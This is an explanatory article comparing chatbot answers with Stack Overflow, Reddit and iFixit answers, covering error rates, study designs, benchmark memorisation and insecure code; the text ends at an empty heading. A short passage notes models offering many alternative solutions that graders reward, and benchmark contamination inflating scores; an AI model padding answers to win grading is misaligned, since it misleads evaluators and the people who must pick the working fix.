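# Language model answers and community question-and-answer sites compared on accuracy and type of error

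## How answers are produced, checked and compared

A community question-and-answer site is a public website where users post questions, other users answer them, and readers vote and comment on the answers. The best known, Stack Overflow, opened in 2008 for programming questions and grew into Stack Exchange, a network of more than a hundred such sites on subjects from mathematics to cooking. Reddit hosts advice forums on many subjects, including medicine and device repair, and the repair company iFixit runs iFixit Answers. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, so it can write an answer to almost any question. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it made asking a chatbot questions a common habit. Many people now ask a chatbot questions they would once have posted on a forum, and researchers began comparing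 the two kinds of answer within a month of ChatGPT's release.

### One question on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow shows rival answers to a question on the same page. One question, asked in 2010, had 22 answers by 2019. The user wanted to turn a number of bytes into readable text in the programming language Java, so that 1024 would come out as "1 Kb". Lundblad (2019) describes answering it in *The most copied StackOverflow snippet of all time is flawed!* Somebody had already posted a solution that tried each unit in turn, from exabytes down to bytes. Lundblad thought he could do better and posted a shorter one that found the right unit with a logarithm.

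Readers vote each answer up or down. An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and the site lists the highest scores first (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, *The Myopia of Crowds*, 2016), so earlier voters largely decide what later visitors read. Lundblad's answer collected more than a thousand upvotes. The person who asked can also mark one answer as accepted, usually because it helped. Acceptance reflects the judgment of a single reader who did not know the answer beforehand, and many askers never accept one. In Burghardt and colleagues' data, which run to September 2014, askers on the technical sites accepted an answer 59% of the time.

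A reader who spots a fault can comment under the answer, and the author or an experienced user can edit the text. An early version of Lundblad's answer mixed up the two meanings of a kilobyte (1,000 bytes and 1,024 bytes), and the correction came quickly. Another bug, which made the code print "1000.0 kB" instead of "1.0 MB" when given 999,999 bytes, lasted nine years. When Lundblad wrote about it in 2019, all 22 answers had some version of the same fault, and programmers had pasted his code into thousands of places on GitHub, the code-hosting site. He published a corrected version, but correcting an answer does not fix code that people have already copied. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that only 20.5% of answers that someone had observed to be out of date ever got an update.

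Each upvote on an answer also earns its author 10 points of reputation, according to Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, and the total appears beside the author's name. On Meta Stack Exchange, the network's forum about itself, users have long needed 15 points to vote up, 50 to comment on anyone's post, 125 to vote down and 2,000 to edit other people's posts without review. At 20,000 a user becomes a "trusted user" and can vote to delete answers with negative scores. This status is based on upvotes gathered on any subject, not on credentials. Under these thresholds, a newcomer who noticed a mistake could post a rival answer but could not comment under the faulty one.

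The company has been loosening these rules. Stack Overflow (2025) introduced "free votes" for users who have not yet earned the right to vote. On February 19 of the following year, Stack Overflow (2026) let all users post questions that call for opinion and experience, moving away from what it called the "single right answer". Nearly every comparison with a language model so far uses the older kind of question, which is supposed to have one right answer.

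### Reddit and iFixit

Reddit has upvotes and downvotes but no mark for an accepted answer, so readers can see which replies others liked but must search the thread for signs that the advice worked. Some forums also label expertise. On r/AskDocs, a medical forum, anyone may reply, but moderators check the credentials of health professionals and add a tag such as "physician" to their replies. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) took its human answers from this forum. So did *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026). Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues note that they did not verify the tags and could not tell a physician's specialty or experience. A cardiologist answering a question about a rash could carry the same tag as a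 dermatologist.

iFixit Answers uses reputation too, with a small charge for criticism: a user who votes a post down loses a little reputation, which iFixit describes as a way to keep people sparing with it.

### The same question, put to a model

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. That text includes both right and wrong answers from Stack Overflow and Reddit threads. The result, called a base model, will continue whatever text it receives. The developer then trains it further to behave as an assistant. In the standard method, people read two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to give answers scores that predict those choices, then adjusts the first model until its answers score higher. Developers now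 often add rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

A chatbot answers the byte-count question in seconds, whereas the median wait for a first answer on Stack Exchange was 2.77 hours in Burghardt and colleagues' data. But the chatbot's reply comes without competing answers, a score or an author's name. If the code prints "1000.0 kB", only the person who asked could notice. The model may well fix the code if that person objects, but other users don't see the fix. The next person to ask gets a new answer, which may have the same bug.

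Hundreds of thousands of people had viewed Lundblad's forum answer, but the bug was still there in 2019, so a forum's answer is not necessarily safer than one from a private chat. Once he found the bug, he could post a correction publicly, which a private chat does not allow.

### What the studies measure

Two early studies of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, differ mainly in that one measured which answer people preferred and the other measured whether the answer was correct. In Ayers and colleagues' study, health professionals preferred the chatbot's reply to the physician's in 78.6% of 585 ratings. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. The subjects also differed, so these seemingly contradictory results can both be true.

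To measure correctness, researchers need a reference answer that they treat as right. Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers, sentence by sentence, with the accepted Stack Overflow answer and with documentation and tutorials. They marked factual errors (such as an invented link or a function that does not do what the answer claims), conceptual errors (misreadings of the question), code that fails and misused terms. They counted an answer as incorrect if it had even one error. This rule is strict, so some of the 52% marked incorrect may still have been useful to a careful reader. In *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) had technicians write reference answers to 991 questions from Reddit. A language model, called a model judge in this role, then compared each answer with the technician's and scored its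 correctness from 1 to 5.

Preference ratings do not require a reference answer. Three health professionals read each of Ayers and colleagues' 195 questions with both replies, unlabelled and in random order, said which was better, and rated quality and empathy on five-point scales. The researchers averaged the ratings because they considered this method suitable for judgements with no ground truth. Raters may still prefer an inaccurate reply. Kabir and colleagues tested this with 12 programmers, who preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and overlooked its misinformation 39% of the time.

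Such ratings also may not be fully blind. The chatbot's replies to the patients averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, a difference that could easily reveal the source. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of questions about medicines, evaluators at three levels of expertise recognised the chatbot's replies in 69, 70 and 70 of 70 cases. Recognition can affect ratings. The raters in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* found replies more empathic when they believed a physician had written them, whoever the real author was. If Ayers and colleagues' raters had the same bias and recognised the chatbot's replies, their ratings would understate how much they liked the text, but would not show whether it was correct.

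Readers of these studies presumably most want to know what happens to people who follow the advice, but researchers have measured that least. The best example comes from forums. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work that traced insecure code from Stack Overflow into 196,403 Android apps. Attackers broke into several prominent apps containing such code and stole passwords and card numbers. Investigators could trace the code because the original answers were public. Matching an app's code to someone's private chat with a language model would be much harder. In medicine, Ayers and colleagues left patient outcomes to future randomised trials.

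### Four problems of design

If a study treats the accepted answer as correct, that answer can never be marked wrong, and a model that corrects a mistake in it loses marks. This matters in practice because Chen and colleagues found insecure code in 239 (45%) of the 536 accepted answers on Java security that they examined. Kabir and colleagues partly avoided the problem by consulting other sources and recording disagreement with the accepted answer separately from error. They found that 48% of ChatGPT's answers were correct but only 22% were consistent with the accepted answer, so at least 26% were correct but would have been marked wrong if graded by agreement alone. However, they did not count errors in the accepted answers by the same procedure, so there is no human error rate to compare with ChatGPT's 52%.

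Reference answers written by experts are better, though they may not be fully independent of the forum. To save effort, Rahman and colleagues gave their technicians the five most upvoted Reddit comments on each question. This could have introduced popular mistakes into the reference answers, although each technician had over ten years' experience and a second expert checked every answer.

Some comparisons use only or mainly questions that already have a good human answer. Ayers and colleagues drew only exchanges in which a verified physician had replied. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, a comparison using 100 questions from a German patient forum, left out every question that the forum's expert had not answered. *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023) compared the model mainly with accepted and most popular Stack Overflow answers. Researchers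 need a reply to compare, but this selection leaves out the questions a forum fails to answer. About 10% of the questions in Burghardt and colleagues' data went unanswered, and another 42% got a single answer, with no other answer to check it against. In *UQ* (2025), Nie, Liu and colleagues found roughly three million unanswered questions on 80 Stack Exchange sites. Only about 1% of them passed the paper's filters for age, views and votes, so many may be neglected rather than hard.

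It's unclear whether this sampling favours the forum or the model. It excludes questions the forum failed to answer, but questions that a volunteer could answer are probably easier for the model too.

**Answers in the training data.** Kabir and colleagues found that 53% of ChatGPT's answers were correct on questions posted before its release, against 42% on later ones. They took this as a sign that the model does better when its training data cover the topic. That is plausible, but a drop over time is weak evidence of memorisation. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) studied programming problems on which models had done worse when the problems dated from after their training data ended. The drop disappeared when a language model rewrote the problems.

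*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It gave base models a few solved test problems and one new one, let them keep writing past the answer, and checked whether they reproduced other problems from the same test word for word. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, including the reference solutions and in one case a typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%, so the problem varies widely between models. The study tested benchmark questions rather than forum threads, but a popular thread is just as public. Memorising a thread does not always help, because a model that had memorised the 22 answers to the byte-count question would also have memorised the bug.

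Kabir, Ayers and Cornelisse and their colleagues all pasted each question into a fresh chat and kept the first reply, so the model had only one turn. On a forum, somebody might first ask which version of the software the person was running. Rahman and colleagues list the single reply among the limits of their own test, because in real repair work people come back with new symptoms, photos or measurements after each step, and one reply can only be initial guidance. How much this limits a study depends on how much conversation the forum offered. In Ayers and colleagues' sample, 182 of the 195 exchanges were one message from the patient and one reply from a physician, so the physicians mostly had a single turn as well.

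## Programming: ChatGPT against accepted Stack Overflow answers

Kabir and colleagues presented their finding of a 52% error rate at a conference in 2024, but they graded answers from 2023 by GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. The study is still worth reading closely because few later researchers have graded answers in as much detail.

### The sample and the labels

Kabir and colleagues ranked the questions in a March 2023 copy of Stack Overflow by number of views. They drew 517 questions in total from the top tenth (about 28,750 views on average), the middle (905 views) and the bottom tenth (42 views). Within each band they took similar numbers from before and after ChatGPT's release, and similar numbers of conceptual, how-to and debugging questions.

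A stratified sample like this makes it easy to compare groups, but the sample as a whole doesn't resemble the site. A third of the questions had hardly any readers, and nearly half came from the few months after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT did worse on both groups. If the sample had reflected what people actually read on Stack Overflow, the error rate would have been closer to the 45% found for popular questions.

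Two authors then labelled ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence. On their first 20 answers, their agreement was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.45 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They rewrote and merged labels until they reached 0.83 on a fresh set of 20, which is good for this kind of work. They then divided the remaining answers between them, so a single person judged most of the 517. The labelling took 216 person-hours, or about 25 minutes per answer.

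### What ChatGPT got wrong

Besides the errors, 77% of ChatGPT's answers contained something the reader did not need, 78% differed from the accepted answer on some point, and 35% skipped part of the question or gave an incomplete solution. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the human answers averaged 214. The human answers varied almost three times as much in length, so ChatGPT apparently wrote much the same amount regardless of what the question needed.

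Kabir and colleagues sorted the errors into four types:

| Type of error | Share of incorrect answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 54% | A user asked how to use public and private access modifiers, and ChatGPT explained the benefits of encapsulation |
| Factual | 36% | A link that does not exist, or a claim that a function solves a problem when it does not |
| Code | 28% | A loop that runs only while a number is both below 0 and above 10 |
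| Terminology | 12% | The word "perl" as a header on Python code |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one answer could contain several types of error. Conceptual errors, in which ChatGPT misread the question, appeared in 54% of the incorrect answers, or roughly 28% of all 517 answers.

In one of these cases, a user wrote that the "file upload area" of a web page was not working. The user meant the control that visitors click on. ChatGPT took it to mean the act of uploading and suggested checking the file path and the browser's rules on requests between sites. The accepted answer was to give the input field the right identifier in the page's code. Each of ChatGPT's suggestions might be sound advice for a different problem, so checking it against documentation would not reveal the mistake. Kabir and colleagues therefore argued that methods for reducing invented facts would not fix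 the largest group of errors.

Among the code errors, 48% were wrong logic, 39% were wrong use of an API (the set of functions that a library offers to other programs), 11% were incomplete code, and 2% were syntax errors. This mix is unfortunate for the person asking, because faulty logic can run without an error message and give a wrong result. A syntax error usually stops the program at once, and a call to an invented function fails when the code runs.

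ChatGPT was correct on 55% of the popular questions, 46% of the middle group and 42% of the unpopular ones. The type of question made no significant difference. Kabir and colleagues attributed the popularity gap, like the 11-point gap between older and newer questions, to training data, because the web has more text about popular topics for the model to learn from. That probably explains part of the gap, but popular questions also tend to be general ones, such as how to sort a list, while a question with 42 views may concern one person's unusual set-up and would be harder for anyone to answer.

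The split by date also has a problem. The researchers divided the questions at ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but as Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025) point out in *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021. Questions from the 14 months in between counted as old although the model could not have seen them. If exposure to the answers matters, the real gap between seen and unseen questions could be larger than 11 points.

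### Whether programmers noticed

The 12 people in the user study were seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one professional software engineer. Kabir and colleagues randomly picked eight of the 517 questions. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight incorrectly. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and the human one in the same format, rated both, said which they preferred and guessed which one ChatGPT had written. They had 20 minutes, enough for about five questions each. They could run code and search the web, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT.

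Even with those tools, the 12 participants failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers. Seven said afterwards that the explanations had seemed logical and insightful, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Familiarity with the topic did not significantly affect how often they missed an error, though with so few participants only a large effect would have been detectable.

Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they did prefer, 77% were incorrect. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT's style drew people towards wrong answers, because ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, and about 63% would be expected if correctness had played no part in those choices. With only about 20 such choices, the difference between 63% and 77% is roughly three answers.

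The participants also identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, partly from its formal language and tidy structure. A separate analysis of 2,000 pairs of answers found that ChatGPT used tentative words such as "perhaps" 10% less often than the people answering, and warned less often about the side effects of a solution. Omitting such a warning can matter a great deal in practice, but it does not count towards the 52%.

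### What the human error rate might be

Some of the accepted answers would surely have failed the same strict test, but nobody knows how many because Kabir and colleagues did not grade them.

*Can ChatGPT replace StackOverflow?* (2023) cites a 2018 analysis in which 31% of the code examples in Stack Overflow answers misused an API in ways that could cause unexpected behaviour. About 15% of ChatGPT's 517 answers contained a code error of any kind. These figures don't show that ChatGPT wrote better code, because the 2018 researchers checked each example against a list of rules for using the API properly, which can expose faults that a person would miss when comparing an answer with the accepted one.

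Acceptance also does not always identify the best answer. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), evaluators chose the best answer to each of 220 questions without seeing votes or authors' names. They picked the accepted answer 66% of the time. Many of the other accepted answers may still be correct, since the evaluators were not marking errors.

A fairer design grades human and model answers on the same scale, as *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) did for beginners' questions. Answers from teachers working under time pressure averaged 2.92 out of 5, and those from Gemini 3 Flash, a recent Google model, averaged 3.335. Teachers in a hurry differ from Stack Overflow volunteers, who can choose questions they know about. Still, the teachers' average shows that it would be misleading to treat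 human answers as free of error.

The user study is the only direct comparison for GPT-3.5. Its participants rated the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.21. Accepted answers therefore probably contained fewer errors than ChatGPT's in 2023, but how many fewer is unknown.

### Why other studies reported better results

Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms*, found that a model correctly answered 71 of 100 JavaScript questions and 75 of 100 Python questions. They call the model ChatGPT, but it was text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model of the same generation. Its training data ended in June 2021 and all the questions dated from 2022, so it had not seen the answers. Its much higher accuracy than ChatGPT's 48% is therefore hard to explain by a better model or more exposure to the questions.

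Most of the difference probably comes from the grading. Hasan and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its solution matched the accepted answer or another upvoted answer, produced the desired result when run, or agreed with the software's documentation. An answer with a working solution and a false remark elsewhere would pass this test but fail under Kabir and colleagues' rule. Text-davinci-003's answers were also only about a third as long as the human ones, which left less room for false remarks. Hasan and colleagues also used different questions, all of which had an accepted answer containing code and concerned two of the most widely used programming languages.

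The 71% and 75% also count questions as wrong when the model gave no usable answer, which happened on 18 of the JavaScript questions and five of the Python ones. When it did answer, it was correct 87% of the time on JavaScript and 79% on Python. Those numbers are more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust an answer they have received. As before, the accepted answers served as a reference and were not graded. In a survey of 14 professionals, 57% thought the human answers were more accurate, but they had judged only two questions.

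Da Silva and colleagues took 384 questions from before ChatGPT's release and 384 from after, and gave them to GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7b, a small model from Meta that people can run on their own computers. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its content, then calculated its similarity to the accepted answer, with 1 being the most similar. They did not grade the answers for correctness. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.64 and Llama 0.62, and neither model's score differed significantly between older and newer questions.

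These similarity scores do not mean that 64% and 62% of the answers were correct. One user asked how to find all the keys in a Java table whose values were empty. Llama's answer had a similarity of 0.89 to the accepted answer, but its code returned the empty values instead of the keys. Another user wanted to export a fillable form from Microsoft's Power BI software. GPT-3.5 correctly replied that this was impossible and suggested alternatives, but its answer had a similarity of only 0.10. Da Silva and colleagues concluded that low similarity does not show that an answer is bad, and their Java example suggests that high similarity does not show that it is good. So the lack of change in similarity between older and newer questions does not contradict the drop in correctness that Kabir and colleagues found.

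They also asked the two models to rate how closely the meaning of each answer matched the accepted one, but this worked poorly. A researcher who labelled a sample by hand put about 44% of the answers in the low categories, compared with 22% for GPT-3.5 and 7% for Llama. The two models' ratings hardly agreed, and GPT-3.5's ratings were not very consistent when it was asked three times.

Both models had more trouble with questions about frameworks and libraries, the ready-made components from which programmers build software. These questions accounted for 40% of the GPT-3.5 answers least similar to the accepted ones, but only 24% of the most similar. Llama showed nearly the same pattern. Both models did well on the standard features of popular libraries and worse on unpopular features or on conventions that programmers know but rarely write down. In one case, a user could not log in with a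 valid password. The accepted answer was that the application had to hash the password, or convert it into a scrambled form, before storing it. GPT-3.5 discussed credentials and creating users but never made that point.

### GPT-4 and the models of 2024

Kabir and colleagues tested a stronger model, GPT-4, on 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly. It got six right, and its other 15 answers had the same kinds of error as GPT-3.5's. If GPT-4 had corrected the same proportion of all the wrong answers and made no new mistakes, the error rate would have fallen from 52% to about 37%. This figure is a guess from 21 questions, and it is optimistic because the researchers did not test GPT-4 on any question that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly.

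Grading by hand at 25 minutes an answer is too slow for large tests, so later researchers mostly used model judges. In *StackEval*, Shah, Genc and Araci (2024) built a test of 925 Stack Overflow questions, with a second set of newer questions that they planned to renew twice a year. An answer counts as acceptable if the person could proceed without searching further, which is closer to what programmers care about than whether every sentence is true. When GPT-4 Turbo could see the accepted answer, its verdicts agreed with those of human experts 84.4% of the time. That is much better than the judges in Da Silva and colleagues' study, which were weaker models using a five-step scale. But once a model's error rate falls to around the judge's own, nearly one answer in six, it becomes hard to tell the model's mistakes from the judge's.

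Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) used harder questions in *Beyond Code Snippets*. They collected 1,318 Stack Overflow questions with accepted answers and matched them to 134 large open-source Java projects. Some require knowing how several files or components of a project work together. The researchers gave 482 of the questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, and had both models rate every answer from 1 to 10 against the accepted one. Claude averaged 6.67 and GPT-4o 6.94.

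Claude and GPT-4o both did worse on questions posted after the date the researchers took as the end of the models' training data. Claude's rating fell from 6.59 to 5.44 and GPT-4o's from 6.97 to 5.97. Some answers also read almost like copies of the accepted ones. Alebachew and colleagues concluded that high ratings often came from reproducing Stack Overflow answers rather than reasoning about the code.

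There is good reason to think this happened, but the paper gives only five examples of near-verbatim answers and no count, so it does not establish how often. Some of the five are weak evidence. In one, the model repeated the advice to replace Java's basic number type `int` with `Integer`, which is the correct fix and leaves little room for different wording. In another, the shared phrase was "Stateful Behaviour", the software documentation's own name for the feature. A model could have learned both without reading the threads.

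The fall in ratings is stronger evidence, and may understate the effect. The researchers used June 1, 2024 as the dividing date for GPT-4o, but the model was released in May, so the earlier group must include some questions it had not seen. But newer questions often concern newer versions of software, and a model that has never read about a new version will do worse on it even if it has memorised nothing. When the researchers gave Claude access to the projects' source code, its ratings rose to 7.00 on the earlier questions and 5.68 on the later ones, so the gap remained. This could mean that the later questions were harder, or that the search tool often failed to find the right code.

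*How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) compared the Python libraries that models recommended for older Stack Overflow questions with those they recommended for questions they had probably not seen. The two sets of libraries were about equally popular and well maintained, so these qualities do not seem to depend on the model having seen the question. This is little evidence about whether the rest of each answer was correct.

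### Current models

No published study appears to have repeated Kabir and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence grading with a model from 2026, but there is plenty of indirect evidence that a current figure would be much lower than the 52%. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real faults that users reported in open-source projects. GPT-4.1, from early 2025, scored 54.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from 2026, scored 95%.

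Memorisation also inflates these numbers. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gave models only a task's ID number and a few fragments of the problem description. Every model tested recalled something specific about the affected files or the repair in more than 65% of the tasks, and parts of the actual fix or its tests in more than 18%. But memorisation is unlikely to explain all the progress. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, *Beyond Passing Tests* reports 55.6% for GPT-5.2 from late 2025 and 80% for Fable 5.

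These tests also differ from answering a forum question because the task comes with the project's code, which a model can typically run before trying again. Somebody who pastes a question into a chatbot may get a single reply based on a partial description. Even so, a model that can repair most faults in large projects is unlikely to still get half of Stack Overflow's questions wrong. Faulty logic like GPT-3.5's, such as loops that could never run, is probably much rarer now.

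Factual errors have been more persistent. *CodeSimpleQA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,498 short programming questions, each with a single answer verifiable in documentation. GPT-4o scored 50.7 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 67.2. GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, scored 88.4 on operating systems and 47.5 on web technologies. The questions are deliberately about details, so the error rate in ordinary answers should be lower. But the results show that a model can write good code and still be wrong about what a particular setting or function does.

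Language models are also weak on questions that depend on a particular project. Alebachew and colleagues noticed low ratings for answers about configuration and connecting one piece of software to another, and higher ratings for answers that explained concepts or the use of a well-documented API. They did not classify the questions formally, but the pattern resembles what Da Silva and colleagues saw with GPT-3.5. In *SWE-QA* (2025), where newer models including GPT-5.1 answered questions about whole projects, the "what" and "where" questions were the hardest.

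The closest modern counterpart to the 2023 study concerns hardware description languages, which engineers use to design computer chips. In *When LLMs Over-Answer*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 363 Stack Overflow questions on these languages among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5. Nineteen engineers compared the replies with the accepted answers and found that 51% of the replies fully covered the accepted answer, 41% covered part of it and 8% missed it altogether.

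The 51% is not an accuracy rate, because Hu and colleagues did not test the code, and they stress that a model can reach a different solution that works equally well. It also isn't directly comparable with the 22% of GPT-3.5's answers that were consistent with the accepted ones, because Kabir and colleagues counted extra solutions as an inconsistency. The 8% is perhaps the most informative figure, because answers that misread the question would usually fall into this group, and GPT-3.5 misread about 28% of questions. The topics and methods differ too much to say how large the improvement is, and the models may have been trained on these threads.

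The models' answers contain about as much unnecessary text as before. The engineers marked 69% of them as verbose and 66% as redundant, compared with 6% and 4% of the accepted answers. The engineers could see which answers came from a model, which may have influenced them, but the gap is too wide for that to fully explain it. Despite the verbosity, they found the model's answer more readable in 58% of cases and the human answer more readable in 35%.

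Redundant answers often gave several solutions to one problem. GPT-5.4 gave an average of 5.5 separate solutions per question. Offering alternatives raises the chance that one of them is correct, and a grader who looks for the accepted solution anywhere in the text will reward this, but the person with the faulty circuit still has to work out which one to try. Hu and colleagues built a system in which several copies of a model debate the proposed solutions and discard the weaker ones. It cut the average number of solutions across the four models from 4.0 to 2.5. For the two models they checked, the remaining solutions were slightly closer to the accepted answer than the full list had been.

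## Security code: vulnerable snippets from both sources

Unlike Kabir and colleagues, security researchers have been able to grade both sources by the same standard, because software can scan code from either one for known weaknesses. Security is also a hard test for both sources because insecure code usually runs and does what the asker wanted, so the asker may not notice a problem until somebody attacks the program.

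### The same scanner for both sources

Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, used Chen and colleagues' collection of Stack Overflow answers about Java security, which date from 2008 to 2017. They gave GPT-3.5 the full text of each question and asked for Java code that would compile. Then they ran the human code and the model's code through CodeQL, a GitHub tool that searches code for patterns known to cause security problems.

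CodeQL needed Java code that compiles, and only 216 of the 3,739 snippets the researchers extracted from Stack Overflow did. After they also removed ChatGPT code that didn't compile, 108 pairs remained. The comparison therefore covers small complete programs and leaves out the fixes of a few lines that people often copy from Stack Overflow.

CodeQL found 248 vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's snippets and 302 in Stack Overflow's. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the test treats vulnerabilities as independent, even though they cluster within snippets. One Stack Overflow snippet had 24. When Hamer and colleagues compared the snippets pair by pair, which avoids this problem, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.25). The median was two vulnerabilities per snippet for both sources, and 87 ChatGPT snippets had at least one vulnerability, compared with 83 from Stack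 Overflow. The study therefore gives little reason to think that either source was safer.

Half of the gap between the totals comes from weak cryptographic algorithms, which CodeQL flagged 122 times in the forum's code and 95 times in ChatGPT's. The age of the answers could explain this. Some of the forum's answers date from a decade or more before the 2023 version of GPT-3.5, when fewer people knew these algorithms were unsafe.

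ChatGPT did worse on hard-coded credentials (passwords or keys written directly into the code), with 36 cases against 20. The prompt may partly explain this, since a complete program needs some password in it. The difference is also only just significant (p = 0.03), and comparing 25 types of weakness would produce about one such result by chance on average.

### Checking one source against the other

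Hamer and colleagues' figures give some idea of how useful it would be for a cautious programmer to compare ChatGPT's code with the answer on Stack Overflow. Counting each type of vulnerability once per snippet, they found 158 in ChatGPT's code and 183 in Stack Overflow's. Of the 274 distinct vulnerabilities, only 67 (about 25%) were in both versions of the same answer.

The low overlap could help readers who compare the two versions. The forum's code did not share 91 of ChatGPT's 158 vulnerabilities, so a careful reader might notice a difference and look into it. The other 67 appeared in both, and a shared flaw such as a broken algorithm would look normal in a comparison. Even where the versions differ, the reader would have to know which differences matter, because two programs for the same task differ in many harmless ways.

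Comparing the ChatGPT and Stack Overflow snippets would rarely have turned up a safe alternative. Judging from Hamer and colleagues' figures, both snippets were vulnerable in about 75 of the 108 pairs. Of the 87 vulnerable ChatGPT snippets, only about 12 had a Stack Overflow counterpart without vulnerabilities. Someone who combined the two versions could also end up with the vulnerabilities of both.

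### Encryption: asking for a secure answer

In *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2024) tested whether asking for security helps. They took 100 Stack Overflow questions about encrypting data in Java. Every question had an accepted answer, and every thread contained code that broke at least one of 13 security rules, for example by using a fixed key or an outdated algorithm.

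GPT-3.5 first answered the questions as posted. Only three of its 100 answers were free of violations, because it mostly copied the insecure parts of the asker's code into its own. When asked for a "secure" solution, it gave 42 answers without violations. When it was then shown each line that still had a problem and asked whether that line was secure, it fixed another 26 answers.

The last step is of limited use because a person who can point to the insecure line already knows where the problem is. Firouzi and Ghafari also told the model to check its own code line by line, without saying where to look, but this did not help.

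People on the forum did badly too. In the larger sample from which the 100 questions came, 209 threads had both an accepted answer and a violation, and only 17 of those answers fixed the problem or warned about it. Of 17 posts that asked directly about security, only two got an accepted answer without a violation. That sample is very small, but it suggests that GPT-3.5 responded better than the forum to an explicit request for security.

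The rules were also strict, and a more lenient grader would have passed many more answers from both sources. Most of the 32 answers that stayed insecure used CBC, a way of encrypting data in blocks that Firouzi and Ghafari consider unsafe when a program exchanges messages with a server but acceptable in some other settings. They always counted it as a violation because they usually could not tell how the code would be used.

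### Newer models

*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (Rashidi, 2026), the closest recent repeat, compared 117 code samples from Stack Overflow with 411 from nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The samples covered 31 tasks, such as storing passwords and checking login tokens. The study used automatic rules to search each sample for secure and insecure patterns.

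The models used secure patterns more often. 95% of their samples for login tokens checked the token's signature, compared with 65% of the forum's. All of their samples for storing passwords used a strong method, compared with one of the forum's six. But the models also used some insecure patterns more often. They hard-coded a secret in 36% of the relevant samples, while the forum's answers never did, and they ran system commands in a risky way in five of 12 samples, compared with one of the forum's seven.

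Much of this may come from how Rashidi collected the code. The models had to write a complete solution, whereas the forum's code came from answers to related questions and may have covered only one step. A short answer about reading a token is less likely to contain either a signature check or a hard-coded secret. Many forum answers were also old, and the study included no closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

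*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, on 12 Java security functions, but did not compare it with a forum. The model misused a security function in 36.6% of the programs that compiled and used the required functions, compared with about 70% for ChatGPT in an earlier study of the same tasks. The researchers had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which may have made its code worse than a user would normally get. When they added descriptions of common mistakes to the prompt, they found none of the mistakes they were looking for in 1,016 valid programs. However, those descriptions came from the benchmark itself, so the prompt in effect listed what the graders would check.

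Other recent results look worse for the models. *CIPHER* (2026) reports vulnerabilities in 70% of GPT-5.1's cryptographic code and 89% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a much smaller and older model, had the lowest rate, at 56%. This is probably because it wrote simpler code with fewer places to find fault, not because it is the best at cryptography. If so, these percentages are a poor guide to which model is safest.

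*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares code written by Claude and by humans on 600 tasks. A scan flagged vulnerabilities in 30.2% of Claude's programs and 22.7% of the human ones. The gap was clear in Python (28.0% against 15.5%) but not significant in Java (16.0% against 12.5%). The researchers chose tasks that earlier models had failed, and Claude often made the same kinds of mistake, so the selection probably made Claude look worse than it would on ordinary tasks.

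None of these studies compares the strongest current models with Stack Overflow's answers using the same test and questions. On Java security, newer models are clearly better than GPT-3.5, but they still write insecure code fairly often when the prompt doesn't mention security.

### Votes, acceptance and reputation

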